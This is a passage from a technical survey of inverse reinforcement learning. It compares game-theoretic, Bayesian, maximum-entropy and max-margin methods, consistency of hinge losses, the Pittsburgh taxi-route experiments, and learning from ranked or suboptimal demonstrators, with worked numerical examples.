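Syed and Schapire avoid choosing a reward. They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a mixture of policies and an opponent then picks the weights that make it look worst next to the expert:

v = max over mixtures, min over w of [w·μ(mixture) − w·μ(expert)]

The weights must be at least 0 and add up to 1, so the worst case puts all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest. The learner therefore tries to make that smallest lead as large as possible.

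The value v is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then reply with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. If v is positive, the learner beats the expert on every feature.

The clumsy expert from the section on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm illustrates the benefit. The expert has features (0.25, 0.25), and the available policies have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An even mixture of the last two has features (0.5, 0.5), so it beats the expert by 0.25 whatever the weights are. The policy with features (1, 0) beats the expert only if the first weight is above 0.25.

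Abbeel and Ng's algorithm plays the same game against a stronger opponent, who may pick any weights of length at most 1, including negative ones. The opponent can penalize any departure from the expert, so the learner can do no better than match the expert. Syed and Schapire point out that their own algorithm has the same limit if a negated copy of every feature is added. Its improvement over the expert therefore comes entirely from knowing which features are good.

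To solve the game, their algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then lowers the weights of the features on which this policy does well compared with the expert, and repeats. The result is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. For k features, their bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's grows with k ln k. Going from 64 features to 128 raises their bound by one sixth and more than doubles Abbeel and Ng's.

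Syed and Schapire tested the game-theoretic algorithm and Abbeel and Ng's projection method on a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, which occurred 1.1 times per second. The projection method reproduced that rate, while the game-theoretic algorithm cut it to 0.5 at the same speed. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method copied this too, but the game-theoretic algorithm drove at medium speed without any collisions or off-road driving. It drove the same way when it had no expert, so the bad demonstrations apparently contributed nothing.

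Changing a feature's units doesn't change whether the learner outperforms the expert on it, so the guarantee that the learner never does worse than the expert holds in any units. But the units affect which feature has the smallest lead, and therefore which mixture of policies the algorithm chooses. The algorithm also returns policies for only one environment. The opponent's weights can't supply the reward function a robot needs for a new map, because they describe a worst case rather than the expert's preferences.

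### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2007, keep all the rewards and give each one a probability. They start from a prior, which says how likely each reward is before anyone sees the expert, and assume that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

exp(α Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the expert. The expert acts at random if α is 0 and almost never makes a mistake if α is very large. The posterior, which is the probability of each reward given the demonstrations, is the prior multiplied by the probabilities of the observed actions and rescaled so that the total is 1.

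A planner needs a single reward, and Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the mean reward under the posterior minimizes the expected loss of value. For a fixed policy, value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy's average value over the candidate rewards equals its value under the mean reward.

In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.5, suppose that the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1) are equally likely, and that crossing a new barrier in front of cell 3 carries a penalty of 0.8. From cell 2, crossing is worth 0.2 after the penalty. Shuttling between cells 1 and 2 instead is worth 0 under the first reward and 0.3 under the second. Crossing therefore gains 0.2 in the first case and loses 0.1 in the second, an average gain of 0.05. The average reward, (0, 0.45, 1), gives the same gain of 0.05, because shuttling is then worth 0.15.

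The demonstration can't justify the choice of prior in the Bayesian method, just as it can't justify the choice of margin. Ramachandran and Amir show that, for a fully known optimal expert, Ng and Russell's linear programme is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it depends on the scale used. A cost that is uniform between 1 and 100 is probably above 10, while one whose logarithm is uniform over the same range is as likely to be below 10 as above it. The Bayesian method's advantage is that it makes the assumption explicit and lets users put what they know about the task into the prior.

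Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect expert. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and led to better policies. But the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, so most states had a nonzero reward, and Ng and Russell's algorithm is designed to favor sparse rewards.

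Choosing the average reward can also produce the wrong policy. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim construct a chain of five states in which the expert always tries to move right. Even with a prior centred on the true reward, the policy for the average reward stays in the leftmost state instead of trying to move right. The most probable reward gives the correct policy, and Choi and Kim conclude that it is the better choice.

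Their example is consistent with the theorem, because the posterior gave some probability to rewards under which the expert was making mistakes, and the average included those rewards. Someone who is certain that the expert is optimal should use a very large α. The average then has to be compatible with the expert's behaviour, because the compatible rewards satisfy linear inequalities and so does any average of them. Either way, computing the average is slow, and Choi and Kim report no result for it on their largest problems, with 576 and 1,024 features.

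### From matching features to maximum entropy

Maximum entropy IRL starts from the feature matching of 2004. Many mixtures of routes have the same average features as the expert, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that adds no further preferences. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so they solve

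maximise −Σ_y p(y) ln p(y)

subject to Σ_y p(y) f(y) = f̄ and Σ_y p(y) = 1

where p(y) is the probability of route y and f̄ is the average of the features in the demonstrations. To solve this, give each feature constraint a multiplier, collected in a vector w, and the last constraint a multiplier ν. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

−ln p(y) − 1 + w·f(y) + ν = 0

and therefore

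p(y) = exp(w·f(y)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(y)) over all routes. The weights w, which enter only as multipliers, now act as a reward. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

The same weights maximise the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient of the average log-probability is f̄ minus the expected features under the model, so it is zero exactly when the features match. The 2004 guarantee then applies, and the model does as well as the expert for any true weights, using one distribution instead of an arbitrary mixture.

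This distribution doesn't depend on units. Recording a feature in millimetres changes the numbers in the constraint but not which distributions satisfy it. The learned weights, however, can depend on units. In the earlier example, the two routes differ by (1, 1). If the expert chooses the better one 90% of the time, the weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = ln 9, or about 2.2. The weights (2.2, 0), (1.1, 1.1) and (0, 2.2) all do so and produce the same probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent from zero ends at (1.1, 1.1). With the second feature in millimetres, it ends at a trade-off of 1 to 100, as the margin did.

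Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that maximum entropy identifies unique reward parameters. The example of the two routes shows that this is true only if the available routes differ in enough ways to determine every weight. Otherwise, maximum entropy determines what the expert is likely to do on the old map but not which reward to use on a new one.

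The method also assumes that an expert dislikes any feature it collects less of than a random chooser would. If the three policies from the game are the only possible routes, matching the clumsy expert's features requires probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which give weights of (−0.69, −0.69). The weights are negative because the expert collects only 0.25 of each feature, while a random chooser would average 0.33. Sampling from the model still matches the expert, but a planner that maximises the learned reward would choose the idle policy (0, 0), although both true weights are positive.

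Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula for environments where each action has only one possible result, and used an approximation for other environments. Snoswell and colleagues give an exact derivation for uncertain results. Among the distributions that match the features, they find the one closest to the distribution that the environment's own probabilities produce. The solution multiplies exp(w·f(y)) by the probability of the chance events along y. Oddly, if an agent has only one action, with two equally likely outcomes worth 0 and 1, the formula gives the better outcome a probability of 73%, as if the agent could influence the outcome. Maximum causal entropy, a later variant by Ziebart and others, removes this problem by leaving the outcome probabilities unchanged.

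### How the margin and entropy methods are related

Despite their different starting points, MMP and maximum entropy IRL minimise special cases of one function:

c_T(w) = T ln Σ_y exp([w·f(y) + L(y)]/T) − w·f(expert)

The number T is called the temperature. With T = 1 and no dissimilarity function L, this is ln Z(w) − w·f(expert), the negative log-probability of the expert's route under maximum entropy IRL. As T falls towards 0, the largest term dominates the sum, and the function approaches

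max over y of [w·f(y) + L(y)] − w·f(expert)

which is MMP's hinge loss. If there are N routes, c_T(w) is never below the hinge loss and never more than T ln N above it. For the 35 billion routes on the 20-by-20 grid, ln N is about 24, so at T = 0.01 the two differ by at most 0.24.

On the 3-by-3 grid from the section on MMP, the hinge loss at the starting weights was 1.8, while c_T is 2.92 at T = 1 and 1.805 at T = 0.1. The temperature also determines how much each route influences the update. At T = 0.1, the route through the trees, the worst violator, has 95% of the influence. At T = 1 it has about a third, and the other routes share the rest.

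| | Without L | With L |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | Maximum entropy IRL | Log-likelihood with a margin |
| T near 0 | How far the expert falls short of the best route | MMP's hinge loss |

The lower left corner of the table shows why MMP needs L. Without L, all-zero weights have no loss, because every route ties for best. Maximum entropy IRL can rule out zero weights without a margin, because at T = 1 they make every route equally likely, which usually describes an expert poorly.

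Leaving out L helps in the parallel-street example, where the expert passes up both a detour and a second street with the same features as its own. MMP learned nothing from this example. Starting from zero weights, maximum entropy IRL gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, and its first update moves the weights in the direction (1, −1), which correctly ranks the expert's route above the detour. Adding the state count as L at T = 1 makes that update about 2,700 times smaller, because the parallel street gets almost all the probability.

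Choi and Kim describe the lower left corner in Bayesian terms, as finding the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior. They call this MMP without the loss function, but that version has no margin. If the prior is centred on zero, the most probable reward is also zero.

Near-zero weights may also explain a puzzling result in Choi and Kim's experiments. On six gridworld problems with ten demonstrations of 50 steps, MMP's weights were among the closest to the true ones, yet its policies lost between 9 and 16 units of value, compared with 0.3 to 2.9 for maximum entropy IRL. Choi and Kim attribute the poor policies to the small amount of data. They give 0.1 as the variance of the true weights. If 0.1 was instead the standard deviation, all-zero weights would have errors of about 2.4 with 576 features and 3.2 with 1,024, close to MMP's errors of 2.38 and 3.17.

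### Returning every compatible reward

Some recent theoretical work estimates the whole set of compatible rewards instead of picking one. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* described this set in 2000. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Metelli and colleagues were the first to analyse how much data is needed to estimate it, in 2021.

Metelli and colleagues measure the error of such an estimate with the Hausdorff distance in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other set. A small error means that the estimate neither misses a kind of compatible reward nor includes one far from compatible. They describe estimating the whole set as postponing the choice of a reward.

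A learner with only recorded data may never see what some actions do, so *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) gives an inner and an outer bound on the set of rewards that fit the expert. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under every environment consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this line of work to imperfect experts.

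The choice of a single reward matters only when rewards in the set rank a new pair of options differently. Suppose the expert preferred one route to another with a feature difference of (1, 1). Every compatible reward then also favours a difference of (3, 3). Some compatible rewards favour a difference of (2, −1) and others don't, so that choice is still open. If the expert also preferred a difference of (0, 1), a difference of (2, 3) would be settled too, because it equals twice (1, 1) plus (0, 1). In general, the demonstrations settle a new choice exactly when its feature difference is a sum of the observed differences, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. Changing the units doesn't change which choices are settled.

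If all the rewards compatible with the demonstrations favor the same choice, any rule for picking one of them is safe. When they disagree, the robot's choice depends on the rule, and it would do better to ask someone.

A robot that can't ask questions still has to pick a reward. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), propose the centroid, the average of the compatible rewards. They derive a formula for it under each of three models of the expert: optimal, maximum causal entropy, and Ramachandran and Amir's. The formulas require only the expert's policy and the set of states the expert visits. If all compatible rewards are equally likely, Ramachandran and Amir's theorem also supports planning with their average. That is a strong assumption, because what counts as equally likely again depends on how someone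 writes the rewards down.

In the corridor, a quarter of all rewards between −1 and 1 make the expert optimal, and their average is (−0.42, −0.17, 0.5).

### The case for staying away from the edge

The best argument for the largest margin is that it protects best against errors in the data. Suppose the expert's features minus those of another route are (1, 1). The weights (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, −0.9) all put the expert's route ahead. With (0.5, 0.5), it stays ahead as long as the error in that difference is shorter than 1.41. The limit is 1 for (1, 0) and only 0.07 for (1, −0.9), so with the last weights a small measurement error could put the other route ahead.

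*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) develops this idea for inverse optimisation, the broader problem of inferring what someone is optimising from their decisions. The compatible weights form a cone with its tip at zero, and each alternative to the expert's decision can add one flat side. The paper proposes the incenter, the direction inside the cone whose angle to the nearest side is largest. Errors in the data tilt the sides, and this direction stays inside the cone under the largest tilt.

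To find the incenter, their method looks for the smallest weights with

w·[f(expert) − f(y)] ≥ ‖f(expert) − f(y)‖ for every alternative y

This margin scales with the distance between features. Dividing the lead by that distance gives the length of w times the sine of its angle to the side that y creates, so the condition requires the same minimum angle from every side. For demonstrations that no single reward explains, they add slack, which gives what they call the augmented suboptimality loss. This loss has the form of MMP's hinge loss, with a general distance as L. They note that the method is equivalent to MMP when the features are linear in the decision, the distance is the Hamming distance (the number of entries in which two decisions differ), and there is a penalty on the length of w.

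Besbes and colleagues had earlier proposed a different centre, the circumcenter, which minimizes the largest angle to any compatible direction. It protects against the worst possible true reward rather than against errors in the data. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even checking this worst case for one candidate is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always do it quickly. The circumcenter can also lie on the edge of the cone, where the slightest error can make it incompatible.

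We can compare several rules directly in the corridor. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards makes no difference, so we can set the reward in cell 1 to 0 and in cell 3 to 1, and look only at cell 2.

| Rule | Reward of cell 2 |
|---|---|
| Any compatible reward | anything from −1 to 1 |
| Ng and Russell, λ below 1 or between 2 and 3 | 0 |
| Ng and Russell, λ between 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| Komanduru and Honorio's smallest gap | 0.33 |
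| Average of the compatible rewards | 0.27 |
| Incenter | 0.27 |

The average and the incenter are nearly the same here, although they come from different arguments. Both would still be far from the true reward of an expert who values cell 2 at 0.9.

Under the argument from errors, a designer who knows how accurate the sensors are also has a reason to choose particular units. The incenter treats errors of the same length as equally serious in every direction. That makes sense if each feature is scaled so that its typical error is 1, but not if one feature is recorded ten times more precisely than another. However, the argument only concerns keeping the expert's score above the alternatives on the training maps. It doesn't establish whether the reward is correct about trade-offs the expert never had to make.

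Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing from the cone. In their test problem, a decision-maker switches six options on or off, subject to four constraints, to minimise a cost that is linear in the options. They drew ten true cost vectors at random and gave each method up to 100 decisions. The incenter and two variants that replace circular cones with elliptical ones clearly outperformed the other methods, both in closeness to the true costs and in the quality of new decisions. The incenter took 98 seconds to run, the circumcenter took 1,323, and a method that accepts any compatible vector took 69. In a second test, which added noise to the costs behind each training decision, the augmented suboptimality loss and its elliptical variant did best.

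The random costs favor any rule that picks a central vector. Each cost was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so the true cost vector was seldom near the edge of the compatible set, and every option used the same units. The results are good evidence that a central choice beats an arbitrary one under those conditions. They don't show that the widest margin is the best central choice, because the comparison included neither the Bayesian average nor maximum entropy IRL.

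## Experts who are not optimal: slack variables, noise models and the taxi-route test (2008 onward)

The rules in the previous section choose among the rewards that explain an expert's behaviour. If the expert makes mistakes, the zero reward may be the only one that explains all of the behaviour, or the rewards that do may not include the true one. Neither the 2004 algorithm nor MMP models how experts make mistakes.

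### Slips, biases and ties

Suppose the expert in the three-cell corridor wants to reach cell 3 but accidentally steps left one time in ten. The feature expectations change from (1, 0.5, 0.5) to (1.08, 0.51, 0.41). After three rounds, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the new values with a mixture of three policies: always going right (64%), shuttling between cells 2 and 3 (28%), and never leaving cell 1 (8%). If the only reward is 1 in cell 3, this mixture is worth 0.41, the same as the expert, while always going right is worth 0.5, so the algorithm has reproduced the loss caused by the expert's slips.

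In MMP, an expert's mistake might appear as a pointless detour in a demonstration. Weights that favour the detour on that map will usually fail on the other maps, so no weights meet all the margins and the slack variables have to absorb the shortfall.

A driver with a steady bias, by contrast, might overestimate motorway traffic and never take the motorway, although it would save time. This driver behaves exactly like one who dislikes motorways. The 2004 algorithm copies the habit, and MMP can meet every margin without slack by penalising motorways. More demonstrations from the same driver would only reinforce the wrong reward.

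A driver who alternates between two equally good roads makes no mistakes. A policy that matches the driver's average features does just as well, because every mixture of the two roads is equally good. But MMP can't score each road above the other by a margin, so it needs slack, and in the earlier example with two such demonstrations it learned nothing. Slack is therefore a poor measure of how well the expert performed, since it can be large for a faultless driver and zero for a biased one.

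### What slack can and cannot repair

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents slack as MMP's advantage over the 2004 algorithm when the expert is suboptimal. If no weights make the expert outperform every other policy, the 2004 algorithm may return zero weights and a zero margin, but MMP can use slack to find an informative reward.

Sometimes it does. Suppose a driver makes ten trips and has two routes to choose from each time. On nine trips the driver picks the route that is one minute faster, and on the tenth gets lost and takes one that is five minutes slower. Let the required lead be 1 on every trip and let w be the penalty per minute. For w between 0 and 1, the total hinge loss is

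9(1 − w) + (1 + 5w) = 10 − 4w

so the best penalty is 1 (leaving out the preference for small weights). MMP treats the tenth trip as an error, and its planner then takes the faster route on all ten trips, which is better than the driver managed.

If the lost driver wastes twelve minutes instead of five, the total becomes 10 + 3w, and the best w is −1/12. Under this weight, longer trips score better, so MMP's planner takes the slower route every time. Slack grows in proportion to the size of a violation, so one large mistake can outweigh nine sensible choices.

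The textbook's own case is also harder than it suggests. When no weights put the expert strictly ahead of every policy, some mixture of the policies has exactly the expert's feature expectations. Write p_j for the share of policy j in that mixture and L_j for its dissimilarity. A maximum is never below an average, so for any weights

max over j of [w·μ_j + L_j] ≥ Σ_j p_j(w·μ_j + L_j) = w·μ_E + Σ_j p_j L_j

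The slack is therefore at least Σ_j p_j L_j. If all the policies have the same dissimilarity, zero weights achieve this minimum, and MMP returns the zero reward too.

If the dissimilarities differ, nonzero weights can need less slack than zero weights, but L then determines what those weights are. The clumsy expert from the section on Abbeel and Ng had feature expectations (0.25, 0.25), which equal a mixture of half (0, 0), a quarter (1, 0) and a quarter (0, 1). If the idle policy (0, 0) has a dissimilarity of 1, the other two have a dissimilarity of 2, and slack is penalized heavily enough, MMP learns the weights (−1, −1). If the dissimilarities are swapped, it learns (1, 1) from the same demonstration. Using the distance between feature expectations as L gives (−0.44, −0.44), although the true weights are both positive. Slack does therefore produce a nontrivial reward, but with this single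 demonstration the designer's choice of L determines even the reward's sign. Demonstrations on other maps could correct it.

When Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL in 2008, they objected that MMP has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They expected this to happen often, partly because people are imperfect and partly because the planner's model may leave out something the expert reacts to, such as roadworks, so that a good decision looks like an error.

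### Three routes and the hinge loss

A slack variable puts a price on an error without saying how likely that error is. The difference matters even with unlimited data.

Suppose a driver takes route 1 on 40% of days and routes 2 and 3 on 30% each. The dissimilarity between any two routes is 1. Let the learner give routes 2 and 3 a score of 0, and route 1 a score of s between 0 and 1. When the driver takes route 1, the hinge loss is 1 − s. When the driver takes one of the others, route 1 is the worst violator and the hinge loss is 1 + s. The expected loss is

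0.4(1 − s) + 0.6(1 + s) = 1 + 0.2s

and the best s is 0. (Negative values of s are worse too.) MMP sees no difference between the routes, however many days it observes. If the driver takes route 1 on 60% of days and the others on 20% each, the expected loss is 1 − 0.2s, and the best s is 1.

Maximum entropy IRL maximizes a log-likelihood, which sets s to the logarithm of the ratio between the frequencies and so reproduces those frequencies. The table compares the two losses when routes 2 and 3 share the remaining days equally.

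| Share of route 1 | Best lead, hinge loss | Best lead, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.29 |
| 49% | 0 | 0.65 |
| 51% | 1 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.89 |

Raising s lowers the hinge loss on days when the driver takes route 1 and raises it by the same amount on all other days. The hinge loss therefore favors route 1 only if the driver takes it more often than all the other routes combined, though taking it more often than each of the others should be enough. If the driver takes route 1 on less than 50% of days, the routes tie, and a planner that breaks ties at random predicts the right route on only a third of days, when always predicting route 1 would be right on 40%. Above 50%, minimizing the hinge loss gives the right route, but the result is the same for a mild preference as for a strong one.

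### When is a max-margin loss consistent?

Statisticians call a training loss consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, also minimises the errors the user cares about. The two-class support vector machine is consistent, but Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, showed that a method can lose this property when extended to more classes, and gave an exact condition for keeping it. Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, examined several such extensions and found some inconsistent. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, restate the result that the hinge loss with an equal margin is consistent only if the most likely answer always has a probability of at least one half. The jump in the table occurs at exactly that threshold.

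MMP scales its margins, so the result for equal margins doesn't settle the matter. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that with more than two possible answers, consistency requires a very particular kind of dissimilarity function. It has to be a distance, and for any three answers y₁, y₂ and y₃ there must be an answer z (possibly one of the three) that lies between every pair:

L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂)

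and likewise for the other two pairs.

MMP's usual count of squares fails this test on ordinary maps. If three streets have n squares each and no square in common, any two of them are n apart, and the three equations put z at a distance of n/2 from each. A route of n squares would then have to share half its squares with each street, which is impossible. Counting wrong letters in handwritten words also fails, because a single letter with 26 possibilities already violates the condition. Squared distance, which isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, fails too. Ratliff and colleagues used it for their four-legged robot's footholds.

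The hinge loss is consistent when L is a distance along a tree, where exactly one path connects any two answers. Suppose there are three parallel streets, L counts how many streets apart two routes are, and the driver uses the streets, from west to east, on 40%, 30% and 30% of trips. The middle street has the lowest expected dissimilarity, 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the western street and 1.1 for the eastern. Minimising the hinge loss also selects the middle street. Scoring it 1 above the others gives an expected loss of 1.4, while equal scores give 1.7. The driver uses the western street most often, but a consistent loss leads to the prediction with the lowest expected L, which may not be the most common choice.

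Nowak-Vila and colleagues also show that any true distance is enough if one answer has a probability of at least one half. An expert who nearly always does the same thing meets this condition, but a group of people may not. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion study of taxi routes, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students to choose between labelled routes on maps of their own city. On the trip the students knew best, no more than 8 of them chose the same route out of seven in any of six situations, such as rush hour or after snow.

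Several repairs exist. One of Liu's two proposals is to truncate the hinge loss. Capping it at 1 makes the expected loss in the 40% example 0.4(1 − s) + 0.6, so the best lead is 1, as it should be. The same cap rescues the driver who wasted twelve minutes, because a blunder then costs no more than any other miss. The price is convexity, and the learner may get stuck in a false minimum. (Liu's other proposal adds bounds as constraints.)

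Nowak-Vila and colleagues keep the loss convex. The ordinary hinge loss can be written as a search for the worst probability distribution over all answers. Their restricted version searches only the distributions for which the demonstrated answer would be the best prediction. In the 40% example, its expected value is 2/3 − s/15, which again gives a lead of 1. It is still inconsistent for some dissimilarity functions, including squared distance. A more elaborate loss, the max-min-margin, is consistent for all of them. But each step towards consistency makes the loss harder to compute, which is a real drawback for a method whose appeal is that it needs only an ordinary planner.

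The theorems assume that the learner can score every route on every map separately. MMP uses one set of weights for all maps, so evidence from a map with a clear favourite can determine the scores on a map without one. Sharing weights can also make things worse, as it did with the twelve-minute blunder. The theorems show that the hinge loss has a flaw that more data won't remove, but they don't show how much it matters in practice.

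### The taxi-route test

Ziebart and colleagues compared the methods on GPS data they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of 9 years, according to the companion study.

Ziebart and colleagues matched the GPS data to the road network with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about a vehicle's position and gives more weight to those that agree with the readings. They then split the data into about 13,000 trips, starting a new one wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used 20% of the rest for training and 80%, or 7,403 trips, for testing.

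The network had over 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared a single set of weights. The 22 features recorded how many miles of a route fell into each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and how often the driver went straight, turned left or right, or made a hard left or right turn. To save time, maximum entropy IRL covered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

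Ziebart and colleagues also tested three other methods. The first predicted the fastest route, using costs based on road speed. The second was MMP. The third was the noise model from Bayesian IRL, in which the driver picks each move with a probability that grows exponentially with the value of the best route after it. They tested this model twice, once with its most likely route and once by giving its learned costs to an ordinary planner. They gave every method the start and end points of each trip.

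| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Noise in each move, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Noise in each move, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy IRL beat MMP by 3.5 percentage points in shared distance and by 6.4 points in trips that matched almost completely, which is about 475 more trips. Ziebart and colleagues report that its improvements over the other methods are statistically significant. The last column applies only to methods that give routes a probability. The difference there means that maximum entropy IRL made the real routes almost three times as likely, on a geometric average, as the other noise model did. (The paper's text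 says that this column refers to the training trips, while the table's caption says the withheld ones.)

The row with the lowest-cost route is the fairest comparison for MMP, because both methods give a planner their learned costs and differ in how they learn them. The noise model still did better than MMP, by 2.5 and 4.2 points, even though the measure was agreement with the expert's route, which is what MMP is trained for. A poor implementation of MMP is also unlikely to explain the gap, since Bagnell co-wrote both the MMP and maximum entropy IRL papers.

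However, the paper doesn't say which dissimilarity function MMP used, and an earlier section showed how much depends on it. The gap between MMP and maximum entropy IRL is also slightly smaller than the improvement maximum entropy IRL made with better data. In the companion study, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips, gave every road segment its own feature, and added the time of day and live traffic reports. Maximum entropy IRL then shared 82.6% of the distance and matched 61.0% of trips almost completely, gains of 3.8 and 8.0 points over the first study. The test trips were different, but the fastest-route method scored nearly the same on both sets. The companion study didn't include MMP, so we don't know how far the extra information would have narrowed the gap.

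The taxi test is good evidence that a noise model helps when many imperfect people supply the demonstrations. It is weaker evidence for maximum entropy in particular, which beat the simpler noise model by only 1.1 and 2.2 points.

### Noisy experts in a simulated world

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can measure how much the learner loses. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) compared learners in a simulated 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. The reward was positive in squares near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. Each move had a 30% chance of going in another direction. The learners received 4 to 128 eight-step demonstrations from an expert who chose actions at random but favoured better ones, as maximum entropy IRL assumes.

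Levine and colleagues computed the best policy for each learned reward and measured how far it fell short of the maximum possible under the expert's true reward. They did this on the original grid and on four new ones. Their own method, along with maximum entropy IRL and a feature-building method called FIRL, consistently did better than Abbeel and Ng's projection method, MMP, Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method and two extensions of MMP. The full results are in a separate supplement, and the paper gives no figures for the weaker methods.

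The design favoured maximum entropy IRL, because the expert's errors followed exactly the noise model that method assumes. But Levine and colleagues scored each reward by its best policy rather than by a noisy one, to avoid penalising the margin methods for not modelling the noise. The true reward also wasn't a weighted sum of the features, which put plain MMP at a disadvantage unrelated to the expert's errors. FIRL, another margin-based method that assumes an optimal expert, was among the better methods. Levine and colleagues think it fell behind their own method probably because the demonstrations were noisy. The result is consistent with the taxi test, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of a more flexible reward.

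### Learning from worse experts

Bad demonstrations are useful when they are labelled as bad. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) sort demonstrators into ranks and look for a reward that separates the ranks. Castro wrote the paper in 2011 and, after a conference rejected it, posted it almost unchanged in 2019.

Suppose an expert at a junction always takes road a. Road b is slightly worse, and road c is disastrous. A reward of 1 for a and 0 for both b and c explains the expert's choices perfectly, but it treats b and c as equally bad. The expert's choices can't correct this, because an expert who avoids both roads never shows how bad either one is.

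With k ranks, numbered from worst to best, their method solves

maximise Σ_r (b_r − a_r) − C × (total slack)

subject to w·μ ≤ a_r + slack for every demonstrator in rank r, w·μ ≥ b_r − slack for every demonstrator in rank r + 1, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The sum runs over the k − 1 gaps between neighbouring ranks. The numbers a_r and b_r are the edges of an empty strip between two ranks, and they also have to stay in order. The programme makes the strips as wide as possible in total. It never runs a planner, because the other demonstrators take the place of the rival policies.

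Ranking demonstrators solves the problem of the clumsy expert. If a second demonstrator does nothing, with features (0, 0), and the clumsy expert is ranked higher, the learned weights become (0.71, 0.71). A planner using these weights chooses a policy with features (1, 0) or (0, 1). Under the true weights of (0.5, 0.5), either policy is worth twice as much as the expert's. Without the second demonstrator, maximum entropy IRL got the sign of the weights wrong, and the sign of the weights MMP learned depended on the choice of dissimilarity function.

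Castro and colleagues tested their method on a 16-by-16 grid in which even rows were better than odd ones, a difference that didn't show in the optimal policy. With demonstrators of four ranks, their method outperformed Abbeel and Ng's algorithm by at least 20%, and they report similar results against MMP. The comparison is uneven because the other methods saw only the best rank, but the point of the paper is to learn from the lower ranks as well.

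They also applied it to taxis in Hangzhou, China, ranking drivers by how little of the day they spent without a passenger. They used ten drivers in each of three ranks. The network had 2,203 road segments, and they had to split it into small areas to make the problem solvable. The learned reward was high for the airport, bus stations and hospitals, and fairly low for the congested centre. This looks plausible, but they report no score for it. The ranking is also questionable, because a driver may be busy due to good shifts rather than a good strategy.

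Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) took ranked demonstrations to neural networks in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, compares pairs of trajectories and replaces the margin with a probability. If J_i and J_j are the total learned rewards of two trajectories, the probability that the second is better is

exp(J_j) / (exp(J_i) + exp(J_j))

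and training makes the observed rankings as likely as possible. A wrong ranking then counts as an unlikely event rather than a violated constraint. On video games and simulated robots, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

T-REX relies on the trend in the demonstrations continuing. If three drivers go at 30, 40 and 50 kilometres per hour and the ranking puts the fastest first, the simplest lesson is that faster is better, but the ranking contains no information about the speed at which that stops being true.

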